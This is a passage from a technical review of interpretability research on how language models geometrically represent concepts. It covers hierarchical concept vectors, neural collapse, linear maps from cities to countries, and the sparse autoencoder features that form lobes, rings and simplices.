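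Counts of word pairs probably don't explain everything that models learn about concepts either. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how open language models arrange about 300 words that appear in the same prompts. The models' arrangements resembled one another much more than they resembled those of word2vec or GloVe, and the gap grew in later layers. Unlike unembedding vectors, the vectors in this study come from inside the models and change with the prompt. The finding therefore limits how far the theory extends but doesn't contradict the results for Gemma's unembedding vectors.

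### An older theory of learning from broad to fine

The idea that a network can learn a hierarchy from statistics alone predates language models. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as being able to fly. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so its training can be solved exactly.

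Their main tool is the singular value decomposition, which breaks the table of items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. In hierarchical data the broadest distinctions are the strongest, because they involve the most items and properties. If the weights start out very small, at a level $\varepsilon$, the time the network needs to learn a pattern is about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

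where $\tau$ sets the overall pace. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the network learns a pattern of strength 3 about 2.4 times as fast as one of strength 1. It therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. The network even makes temporary mistakes on the way: its estimate that a salmon can fly rises while it is learning about animals, then falls once it distinguishes fish from birds. A network with only one layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time and makes no such mistakes.

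This order is chronological, whereas Nava and Wyart's is by the size of the eigenvalues in the finished vectors. Saxe and colleagues also have to supply each item's properties, while word2vec learns from text alone.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, bring the argument closer to language models by replacing properties with contexts, such as "The organism that grows roots is". They decompose a table of which words can follow which contexts. In a small set of such sentences, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. With a simplified loss function, they reuse the earlier solution to show that the model learns stronger patterns sooner. But they treat each context vector as a free parameter instead of computing it with a transformer. Their description of the final geometry also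 assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma-2B has far fewer.

### Simplices that erase meaning

Training can also produce a simplex for reasons unrelated to taxonomy. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after they labelled nearly every training image correctly. The last-layer vectors for all images of a class converged to a single point. The vectors from the common centre of these points to each point converged to equal lengths, with equal angles between every pair. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes. This neural collapse occurred in three types of network on seven standard data sets.

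The simplex produced by neural collapse is perfectly regular, so it contains no hierarchy, with dogs as far from cats as from trucks. Neural collapse comes from pushing the labels as far apart as possible, whereas Park and colleagues' simplices only need enough dimensions and can have any shape.

Language models don't meet the usual conditions for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain that a perfect regular simplex requires at most one more class than there are dimensions, and that collapse normally also requires equally common classes, one correct label per input, and training until the loss is nearly zero. A language model has far too many tokens, and some are much more common than others. The same context can have several continuations, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. Even so, in 230 small models trained on simple children's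 stories, the average context vectors for each next token were spread more evenly over a sphere in larger models and with longer training. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) argues that gathering all the contexts for one token at a single point doesn't minimise the training loss when contexts have several possible next tokens.

Long contexts, however, rarely occur twice, so each one usually appears with a single continuation. Theory then predicts a collapse that would erase similarities in meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis tested this prediction in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) by training small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input consists of a unique number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The correct label combines the general colour and shape, here "red circle".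 Early in training, the vectors grouped inputs that shared a colour or a shape, although the loss treats "red circle" and "red square" as unrelated labels. After thousands of passes through the data, this grouping weakened, and the vectors in the largest models moved towards equal spacing.

The co-occurrence theory could still explain this early grouping, even though no two labels ever share a context. "Dark red" appears before both "red circle" and "red square", so a count of word pairs would connect the two labels. Large language models pass over most of their data only a few times, so their training may end while the meaningful grouping is still there. This is a guess, because these experiments used tiny models and artificial languages. Nava and Wyart call extending their theory to transformer training an open challenge. They can predict the geometry of word2vec from word counts, but can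 only observe that Gemma's looks the same.

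## Does labelled hierarchy appear in middle layers and in names of several tokens?

The WordNet results cover only a model's final layer and single-token words, which leaves out most of the network and most names. "Babe Ruth" has no unembedding vector of its own, so Park and colleagues' method can't place him under "baseball player". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues address both gaps in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They find that a linear map can often recover the parent concept of a place, person or organisation from an activation near the middle of the model. They do not test whether parent and child concepts are also at right angles there.

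### From "Osaka" to "Japan"

Sakata and colleagues call their method linear hierarchical encoding and apply it to trees from five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The tree of places starts with the world and divides it into continents, regions such as Eastern Asia, countries, and about 28,000 smaller places such as Osaka. They use a separate map for each step between levels in each domain, so one map goes from cities to countries and another from countries to regions.

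Take "Osaka is part of Japan". The child's vector $s$ is the activation on the last token of "Osaka", at layer 12 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. By that token the model has read the whole name, so it doesn't matter how many tokens the name has. The parent's vector $o$ is the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" at layer 21. Let $F$ be whatever the layers in between compute to get from $s$ to $o$. $F$ is not linear, but for a small change $\delta$ in the child's vector it nearly is:

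$$F(s + \delta) \approx F(s) + J\delta$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries give the change in each output coordinate per small change in each input coordinate. Sakata and colleagues compute $J$ for eight examples and average the results to get the matrix $W$. They also average over the examples to get a constant vector $b$, so that $Ws + b$ approximates the parent's vector.

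They then run the map backwards, to find the kind of child vector that would lead to "Japan":

$$v_{\text{Japan}} \propto W^{\dagger}(o - b)$$

They average this over examples with the same parent and scale the result to length one to get the concept vector for "part of Japan". They then assign a new city to the country whose concept vector has the largest dot product with the city's activation.

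$W^\dagger$ is a low-rank pseudo-inverse that reverses only the strongest 160 of the 4,096 dimensions of $W$. A full inverse would amplify errors along the directions that $W$ shrinks. For example, if $W$ doubles one direction and shrinks another to a hundredth, reversing it turns an error of 0.1 along each direction of the parent's vector into 0.05 along the first and 10 along the second.

### How often does the map find the parent?

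Accuracy is the share of children that the method assigns to the right parent. Sakata and colleagues call the second measure causality, and they compute it by editing the model's activations. For "Paris", they subtract the vector for France and add the vector for Germany at every layer, and count the edit as a success if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

They compare the method with two others. One uses the average activation of a parent's children as the concept vector. The other is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups of points by the widest possible margin. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each tree.

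| Domain | Accuracy: average | Accuracy: support vector machine | Accuracy: linear map | Causality: average | Causality: support vector machine | Causality: linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
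| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The linear map does best everywhere, even though Sakata and colleagues trained the support vector machine on part of the test data. They did this because the support vector machine can't predict a parent it wasn't trained on. But the linear map has an advantage too, because it uses the model's activation for "Japan", while the support vector machine learns only from examples of children. The scores are also probably a little high, since they come from the layers and rank that gave the best results.

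The interventions are more interesting evidence than the classifiers, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. After one edit, the model described the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, although a similar edit failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player. An edit that only erased the model's information about Paris might leave Germany ahead of France about half the time. The low scores of the averaged vectors suggest that edits don't succeed that easily, but adding random vectors of the same length as a control would settle the question.

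Sakata and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On items that all four models knew, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 and causality from 0.12 to 0.75. Qwen3 14B, the largest, had some of the lowest causality scores, and Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear.

The prompt seems a more likely explanation for much of this. The main experiments use a multiple-choice format, with five solved examples followed by an item and its options. When Sakata and colleagues used plain sentences such as "panther is a" instead, causality for Qwen3 14B rose from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms and from 0.28 to 0.78 for people. The simple averages also improved, and for places in this model they scored 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the linear map.

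### Which items count

Before fitting anything, Sakata and colleagues remove every item whose parent the model gets wrong in the multiple-choice format. This is sensible for studying how a model stores what it knows, but the scores then don't measure how much of the taxonomy the model knows. At the lowest level, the filter keeps 90% of the places for Llama 3.1 8B but only 44% of the research topics.

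The filter also lets lucky guesses through. Suppose the model picks at random among five options whenever it doesn't know the answer. Then it knows about 30% of the topics and guesses another 14% correctly, so it doesn't know roughly a third of the topics that survive the filter, compared with about 3% of the places. This may partly explain why research topics have the lowest scores.

Sakata and colleagues hold out whole branches for testing, so the maps for places are trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. A map can't succeed by memorising that Osaka is in Japan, because neither place is in its training data. This is a clear improvement on the WordNet experiment, which held out individual words, so "dog" could be in the training set when "dogs" was in the test set.

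Averages over levels can still be misleading, because chance accuracy differs between levels. If the candidates are only the held-out parents, a random guess between Asia and Africa is right half the time, while one among their countries is right about 1% of the time. Sakata and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy by depth with a correction for chance. The separate steps can also contradict each other. In one of their examples, the method correctly puts "dolphin" under Cetacea, the group that includes whales, but then puts Cetacea under fish.

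### Does every domain share one hierarchy?

Scores peak when the inverse keeps about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchy occupies a fairly small subspace, but the peak may partly reflect the method. $W$ shrinks each extra dimension that the inverse keeps more than the ones before it, so at some point the added noise outweighs the added information, however many dimensions the model uses.

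They also fitted maps in one domain and tested them in another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the interventions almost never worked. The subspaces that the maps read from also overlapped less across domains than within them. A map that finds a person's occupation therefore gives little control over which country the model assigns to a city.

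It is less clear why accuracy should transfer at all. "Osaka" and "Japan" may already have similar activations, in which case many maps would preserve the similarity, including maps fitted to people. Using the parent's activation directly as its concept vector, with no map, would show how much the fitting adds. Word2vec vectors, which reflect only co-occurrence, would be another useful baseline, because Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which linear maps took specific words to more general ones in such vectors.

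Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies of different domains have similar shapes even though they lie in different subspaces. They compare the sets of concept vectors using persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the ball sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The average distance between two domains' records was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain's record and that of nouns from ordinary text such as film reviews.

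This comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the difference could come from how the vectors were processed. The concept vectors have length one and are computed with a low-rank inverse, whereas the vectors for the ordinary nouns are activations taken straight from the model. Concept vectors made from shuffled parent–child pairs would be a fairer baseline. The same problem affects the scatter plots in which concept vectors separate by depth, because vectors at different depths come from different maps and might separate even if the labels were meaningless.

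### Parenthood without right angles

The study shows that parenthood is often linearly recoverable in middle layers. It does not test for right angles or simplices. Its concept vectors also could not be used for the parent–child test in Theorem 8, because that test depends on the vectors' lengths and these vectors all have length one.

Sakata and colleagues say that Park and colleagues' method doesn't apply to intermediate layers. The theory doesn't apply there, but one could still run the fitting procedure, for example on the activations of many animal names in one fixed prompt. Nested lists would tend to produce right angles there too, so the experiment would need the same controls as at the final layer.

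### No agreed way to measure angles

There is a deeper problem with angles in middle layers. At the final layer, Park and colleagues could define a right angle by its effect on the output, because adding a vector to the context changes the log-odds of two tokens by the same amount in every text. In a middle layer, the effect of adding a small vector $v$ is approximately

$$(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))^\top J_x\, v$$

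where $J_x$ is the Jacobian of all the remaining layers for the text $x$. A direction that leaves the odds of "mammal" against "bird" alone in one sentence may change them in the next. Nor is there a fixed vocabulary of vectors to whiten, as there is at the final layer.

The default is the ordinary Euclidean dot product. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) objects that the coordinates of a hidden layer are not unique, while cosine similarity assumes one choice of them. In a Llama model the choice is more limited than this suggests, because each block begins by dividing the activation by its Euclidean length, up to a constant. Stretching the space would therefore change the output, though rotating it need not. This is probably the best argument for Euclidean angles, but it shows only that the length of the whole activation affects the model's output.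 It doesn't show whether the angle between "mammal" and "animal" does.

Euclidean angles in hidden layers are also biased. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the angles between activations for different entities centre away from 90 degrees consistently across models and layers. A component shared by all activations would have this effect. If that component were as long as the part specific to each entity, two entities with nothing else in common would be 60 degrees apart. The paper proposes an "atomic inner product", under which the angles centre close to 90 degrees.

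That removes the bias but doesn't show that the new angles are meaningful. Subtracting the average activation and whitening would also make the dot product of a typical pair zero, and the covariance would depend on which texts the researcher chose. If one person whitened a layer using news articles and another whitened the same layer using computer code, they could get different angles for the same pair of concepts.

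One could instead derive the inner product from the model's output. In their 2026 paper on the softmax layer, Park and colleagues call two context vectors close if they give similar probabilities. For small changes, the matrix that measures this is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. One could carry it back to a middle layer:

$$G_x = J_x^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid x]\, J_x$$

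But $G_x$ changes with every text, so the angle between two vectors does too. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the covariance is close to zero in most directions, and the angle can become impossible to determine. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of intermediate layers to future research.

Whether two vectors in a middle layer are at right angles therefore depends on the inner product, so readers need to know which one was used and how shuffled vectors behave under it. Sakata and colleagues' accuracy also depends on this choice, because they take the dot product of a concept vector and an activation, and a different inner product could rank the parents differently. Their interventions depend on it less, because adding one vector to another doesn't require an angle, but the size of the edit and the choice of which dimensions to keep still depend on the Euclidean product.

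### One concept, many vectors

Measuring an angle also requires choosing a layer and a prompt. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows 17 concepts through 29 models and finds that a concept's direction rotates substantially between the layer where the concept starts to form and the layer where it settles. The measured rotation is larger when there are more layers between these two points, so the average depends partly on how one divides up the layers. Hu and colleagues compared the activations of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, the word's category or its sensory properties. Changing the prompt moved each word's activations differently, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation.

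Other studies have looked for trees in hidden layers without relying on right angles. Nava and Wyart cite work by Orhan and colleagues, who used linear transformations of activations to recover distances in WordNet. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for a subspace that reproduces the distances between the nodes of a tree and a direction that reproduces their depth. It repeats both fits with shuffled nodes to test how well the method can fit a tree that isn't there, then intervenes on the structure. Its trees come from reasoning tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two nodes, so they concern structure a model computes from a prompt rather than a taxonomy it has learned.

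Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, test without labels whether the distances between the tokens of a prompt resemble distances along the branches of a tree. This can be checked on any four points, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. If one adds the two distances within the pairs for each split, the two largest totals are equal in a tree. Across ten open models, the distances were usually least tree-like in the middle layers and often became much more tree-like in the final ones. Tokens in a prompt are not concepts in a taxonomy, so this is not direct evidence about how models represent concepts such as mammal and animal. But it is a reason not to assume that the shapes found in the unembedding vectors also exist halfway through the network.

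## What geometry is found when features are discovered first?

Researchers who start from discovered features have found that features that fire in the same documents tend to point in similar directions, and that the cloud of features is wider along some axes than others. They have had less success finding small, exact shapes. Li and colleagues looked for both kinds of structure in Gemma-2-2b, another small Google model, using public sparse autoencoders. They worked at three scales, which they call atoms, brains and galaxies.

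### Parallelograms

At the smallest scale, they looked for "crystals", sets of four vectors that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. As in the king and queen analogy, "Vienna" minus "Austria" should be parallel to "Bern" minus "Switzerland". The four points form a parallelogram if the two differences also have the same length, and a trapezoid if they don't.

Li and colleagues searched for relations between features without using labels. They computed the difference between every pair of feature vectors and grouped the differences with k-means, an algorithm that clusters points around shared centres. A tight cluster would suggest that the model uses one direction for one relation. But when they tried this on the features of a sparse autoencoder, they "found mostly noise".

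To find out why, they turned to the early layers, where many features stand for a single token and therefore closely resemble the model's activations. They used activations in place of features and took word pairs from a data set by Todd and colleagues, which groups the pairs by relation. The four points were still usually far from a parallelogram. One cause was word length. In layer 0, the differences between paired words varied most along a direction that mainly reflected how much longer one word's last token was than the other's.

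Suppose, for example, that activations had just two coordinates, one that is 0 for countries and 1 for capitals, and one that is the number of letters in the name. "Vienna" minus "Austria" would be (1, −1) and "Santiago" minus "Chile" would be (1, 3). The cosine between these differences is −0.45, although both subtract a country from its capital. Without the second coordinate, the differences would be identical.

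Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, the method Park and colleagues used for their concept vectors. They kept only the directions that best separated one relation from another. The groups became much tighter and the parallelograms much clearer.

### How much did the labels contribute?

Discriminant analysis needs labels showing which pairs share a relation, so the clear parallelograms depend on labels for both the words and the relations. The parallelograms are also made of activations, not discovered features. Li and colleagues don't report searching the dictionary again after removing the distractors, and they couldn't always say what the distractors were. In their abstract, they present the crystals as part of the structure of the autoencoder's "concept universe", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

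The labels also make overfitting possible, as they do for Park and colleagues' concept vectors. If there are fewer word pairs than the 2,304 dimensions of the activations, some projection will usually make the differences within each relation coincide, even if the pairs are grouped at random. Li and colleagues don't report testing their projection on held-out pairs or comparing it with shuffled relations. They did find the relations easier to separate in the middle layers. Random groups should be about equally easy to separate in any layer, so this is some evidence that the result isn't only due to overfitting.

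The failed search is also weak evidence that discovered features don't form parallelograms, even though this experiment found them only with the help of labels. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 130 million pairs. If 200 of those pairs linked a country to its capital, that would be one pair in 640,000, and k-means would be unlikely to put them in their own cluster. The dictionary might also lack a feature for Vienna.

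### Features that fire together

The middle scale is a better example of starting without labels. Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12, 41 of which fire on a typical token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block.

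They compared five measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient matched the geometry best:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, $m_{00}$ is the number in which neither fires, and the other two count the blocks in which only one fires. If each feature fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks and both fire in 50, $\phi$ is 0.44. If both fire in 10, the number expected by chance, $\phi$ is zero.

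Li and colleagues then split the features into groups, or "lobes", using only these scores. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The researchers used the names of the document collections to interpret the lobes but not to form them.

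Li and colleagues compared the lobes with the feature vectors in two tests. In the first, they grouped the features again, this time by the cosine between their vectors, and measured how closely the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than after they shuffled the labels of the second grouping. In the second test, they used a classifier to predict each feature's lobe from its vector, and it beat the same classifier on random vectors by 74 standard deviations.

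These numbers rule out chance, but they don't show that the match is close. With 16,000 features and two lobes of equal size, the mutual information from shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.00004 in natural units, so 954 standard deviations would be about 0.04. Two identical groupings would score 0.69. The agreement could therefore be as low as 6% of the maximum, though the same number of standard deviations would mean a closer match if there were more lobes.

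Random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat. If an autoencoder splits one concept into several near-copies, the copies will fire in the same documents and point the same way, regardless of how the other features are arranged. Repeating the tests after merging near-copies would be useful, but a division as broad as the one between code and English probably doesn't come from near-copies alone. The result also fits the similarity of siblings among labelled concepts, because in both cases things that occur together in text have similar vectors.

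### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the cloud of feature vectors with a round Gaussian cloud, which has the same variance in every direction. They measured the variance along each principal axis and ranked the axes from most variance to least. Over the first 100 axes, the variance fell roughly as a power of the rank. The exponent was −0.24 in layer 0, −0.47 in layer 12 and −0.25 in layer 24.

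With an exponent of −0.47, the hundredth axis has about 11% of the variance of the first, so the cloud is about a third as wide along it. With an exponent of −0.25, it is a little over half as wide. The features in the middle of the model therefore lie closer to a small number of shared directions. Li and colleagues describe this only as a hint that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. The decline was much weaker in the activations than in the features, so part of it could come from the autoencoder.

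Their other finding at this scale is hard to interpret. Their clustering score is how far the cloud's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, so a higher score means more clustering. Yet they describe the middle layers as both strongly clustered and low on this score.

A round cloud was never a very plausible alternative, since it would mean that the positions of features are unrelated to what they stand for. Rejecting it doesn't show which concepts share directions or why, and Li and colleagues say they haven't explained the structure at any of the three scales.

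### Does superposition explain where features lie?

Sparse autoencoders are based on the theory of superposition, which holds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. The features interfere slightly, but this does little harm if only a few are active at a time. Li and colleagues cite Jake Mendel, who argued in 2024 that this theory doesn't explain where the features lie.

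Mendel imagines a perfect autoencoder, whose features rebuild every activation and each have an accurate description. Mendel thinks that even then, nobody could build an equally useful activation space from the descriptions alone, because the original directions carry information that the descriptions leave out. If superposition fully explained the activation space, any set of nearly orthogonal directions would work. But the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and flattened maps of feature vectors show related features side by side, where arbitrary placement would give a random scatter. The full list of directions would include this information, but Mendel doesn't count a table of numbers that nobody understands as an explanation.

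He thinks it quite possible that a new theory will replace superposition rather than add to it. Suppose a model placed sentences purely by similarity of meaning. A sentence about a blue boat would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about boats. A clustering method would find a "blue" group and a "boat" group, but both would be by-products of the arrangement. The features of an autoencoder could be by-products in the same way.

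The argument is convincing against the simplest version of superposition, in which it doesn't matter which features interfere, but the original theory was already more flexible. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that make correlated features orthogonal if there is room, put them as close together as possible if there isn't, and merge them if space is tighter still. It's also unclear how common rings like the weekday one are. One of the researchers who found that ring looked through about 2,000 groups of features from Mistral 7B and thought only the days and the months were clearly interesting.

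Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, develop the idea about correlated features into an answer to much of Mendel's challenge. They trained small autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia, with far fewer dimensions than words. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its direction, the network's estimate for word $i$ is

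$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The sum is the interference from other words. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.5, dot products of 0.2 with "December" and "carol", and a bias $b_i$ of −0.4. When all three words are present, the estimate for "Christmas" is 0.5, but when it appears alone the estimate is only 0.1. When only the other two appear, it is zero. So the interference helps, provided that related words have similar directions.

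The trained networks could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from the word alone, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. The months formed a ring, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. Groups of related words were clearest when the network had few dimensions. They faded with more dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights.

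Other rings and maps need a different explanation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to identify the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. No pair of cities appeared twice, so the data contained no correlations to copy, but the network still arranged the cities as a map. Keeping only the directions for the two coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%, about chance for four quadrants. A ring or a map can therefore come either from words that occur together or from a quantity the network uses in its computation.

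This is probably the best available account of why related features lie close together. But Prieto and colleagues knew their features in advance, because each one was a word, and their networks are far simpler than a language model. Their results show how a network might place its features, but do not show that a sparse autoencoder would recover them.

### Curved concepts in pieces

Rings and maps are also a problem for the autoencoder, because it can only add straight directions with non-negative weights. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one around the origin. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reach every point on the circle, but a day halfway between two of them needs a weight of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A feature that points straight at that day needs a weight of only 1. The penalty on total weight therefore favours a separate feature for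 each day, as long as the dictionary is large enough.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 features divided it into ever smaller arcs. They worry that common manifolds (here, curved shapes with few dimensions, such as rings or bent sheets) could use up features that rarer concepts need. In one simulation with unfavourable settings, a dictionary of 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts, because most of the features went to a single manifold. But when they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra features soon stopped helping. They leave open which case is closer to real models.

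Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this more directly. They distinguish three outcomes. An autoencoder captures a manifold if the same few features fire at every point on it and together span the space that contains it. It shatters the manifold if each feature covers a separate patch. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many features cover overlapping patches and several fire at each point.

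They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each example was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to fire at once. For each shape, they chose the few features whose directions fitted it best and measured how much of the shape those features alone could rebuild. Scores were highest when about four features could fire at once, and when more could fire, the autoencoders moved towards dilution.

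That peak is odd because four features allow only one for each of the four shapes, but most of these shapes need at least two to four at the same time, so the four together need about ten. The features formed the clearest groups when 8 to 16 could fire, which is closer to what capture should require. The best setting is therefore less certain than the three outcomes.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They built their test manifolds from prompts in which one value changes, such as a temperature ("Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside"), a year, an age or a colour code. The activations formed smooth lines, rings and curved sheets. These shapes also affected the model's output. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the days.

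No small group of features could rebuild these shapes. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added, and levelled off well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupies. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders dilute the manifolds. Some features for calendar years fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Nobody would guess from any one of these features that the years form a curve. However, the main results are averages over all the manifolds and autoencoders, so reconstruction could have been better for some simple shapes.

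### Can groups of features rebuild the shape?

Most of the researchers on this study work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Goodfire addresses the problem by interpreting features in groups. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published by the company, gives the example of temperature. One feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the manifold, and another, about extreme heat, fires at the other. Neither covers the whole range, but together with the features in between they do. This is the same team's plain-language account of the same experiments, so it isn't independent support.

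It is hard to group the features that belong to a manifold without knowing its shape, because they need not point in similar directions. In the circle of seven days, the features for Monday and Thursday would be 154 degrees apart. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they fire. They fit an Ising model, a tool from physics, which scores every pair of features after allowing for how often each fires and for the influence of the other features. The score is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong score of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same manifold.

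They compared five ways of scoring pairs of features, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising scores and a simpler measure of firing together separated the three concepts best, while the cosine between feature vectors failed. The test was small, with only nine features, all chosen with the help of labels. By contrast, the researchers who found the ring of weekdays did so using cosine similarity, and found nothing interesting with a measure of firing together.

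The failure of cosines also does not contradict the lobes in Gemma-2-2b. Li and colleagues counted features as co-occurring if they fired anywhere within 256 tokens. A feature for Monday and one for Thursday may often fire in the same passage but almost never on the same token. Cosines could therefore reflect broad topics without picking out the features that share a ring.

The Ising method recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels to choose the features. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which seems to track the degree of measurement error in scientific text. This is the strongest evidence that discovered features can lead to unfamiliar geometry. It is less clear how often the method produces groups that only look meaningful, and running it on shuffled firing patterns would help estimate this. Goodfire doesn't consider this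 kind of grouping the most efficient approach and says it is working on new designs.

### Simplices without labelled categories

A group of discovered features can also form a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for these shapes in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A point inside such a shape can represent uncertainty. If the corners of a triangle stand for text in the first, second and third person, a point near the middle would represent all three as possible.

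Levinson grouped about 16,000 features by the subspaces their directions span, then fitted a simplex to the activity of each group. This left 13 promising groups. But several features that each cover one patch of a flat region can also look like a triangle, without representing any mixture. So he tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the next token's probabilities better than the best single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed for points near the corners, in the interior, or both, while none of three random groups did.

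A position in a triangle combines information from several features, so beating a single feature is fairly easy. A simple prediction from all the features in the group would be a fairer comparison. The random groups were also mostly larger than the real ones, with 17 to 51 features against 4 to 26. When Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner, the best real group scored 0.42 and the best random group 0.36. He calls the results preliminary, which seems right. Still, this test of a simplex is stricter than those in the work on labelled categories, because it requires the points between the corners to mean something.

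### Labelled vectors miss curves too

Park and colleagues' method would give "day of the week" one vector, on which every day should have the same score. Any ring of days would then lie entirely in directions that don't affect this score. Giving each day its own vector would reveal the ring only if someone plotted all seven, because seven points that lie slightly off a circle span six dimensions and so can be mistaken for a simplex.

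An exact ring in the unembedding vectors would conflict with Park and colleagues' account of natural categories, which requires that every division of probability among a category's members be possible. If the seven days lay evenly on a circle, the two most likely days would always be neighbours, so no context could make Monday and Wednesday the top two.

The problem is using one vector per label, not using labels. Bhalla and colleagues treat a single direction as the special case of a manifold that is a straight ray. They found their own test shapes with labelled prompts, keeping the activation for every temperature or date instead of averaging them into one vector, and looked at the directions along which these activations varied most. A researcher who already suspects that a concept is curved can see its shape this way without an autoencoder.

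## Do discovered features reproduce the hierarchies that people label?

Sparse autoencoders find features that people can arrange into sensible hierarchies, such as birds above chickens, but these features rarely reproduce a labelled hierarchy closely. A general feature often fails to fire on examples that a more specific feature covers, and a feature that seems to match a labelled concept is often broader than that concept.

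### One feature per concept or one per difference

People who train autoencoders hope to find separate features for animal, mammal and bird, but Park and colleagues' theory implies that these might be hard to disentangle. In the theory, the three vectors are strongly collinear, because the mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector. A dictionary of animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal should be cleanly separated and just as easy to interpret.

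Hierarchical orthogonality supports only part of this. It makes animal orthogonal to each difference but doesn't fix the angle between the two differences. In the earlier three-dimensional example, where mammal and bird are similar, the differences are also orthogonal to each other, and the recommendation works perfectly. In the four-dimensional example, where mammal and bird are already orthogonal, subtracting animal from both gives differences with a cosine of −0.5.

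### Why an animal feature can miss dogs

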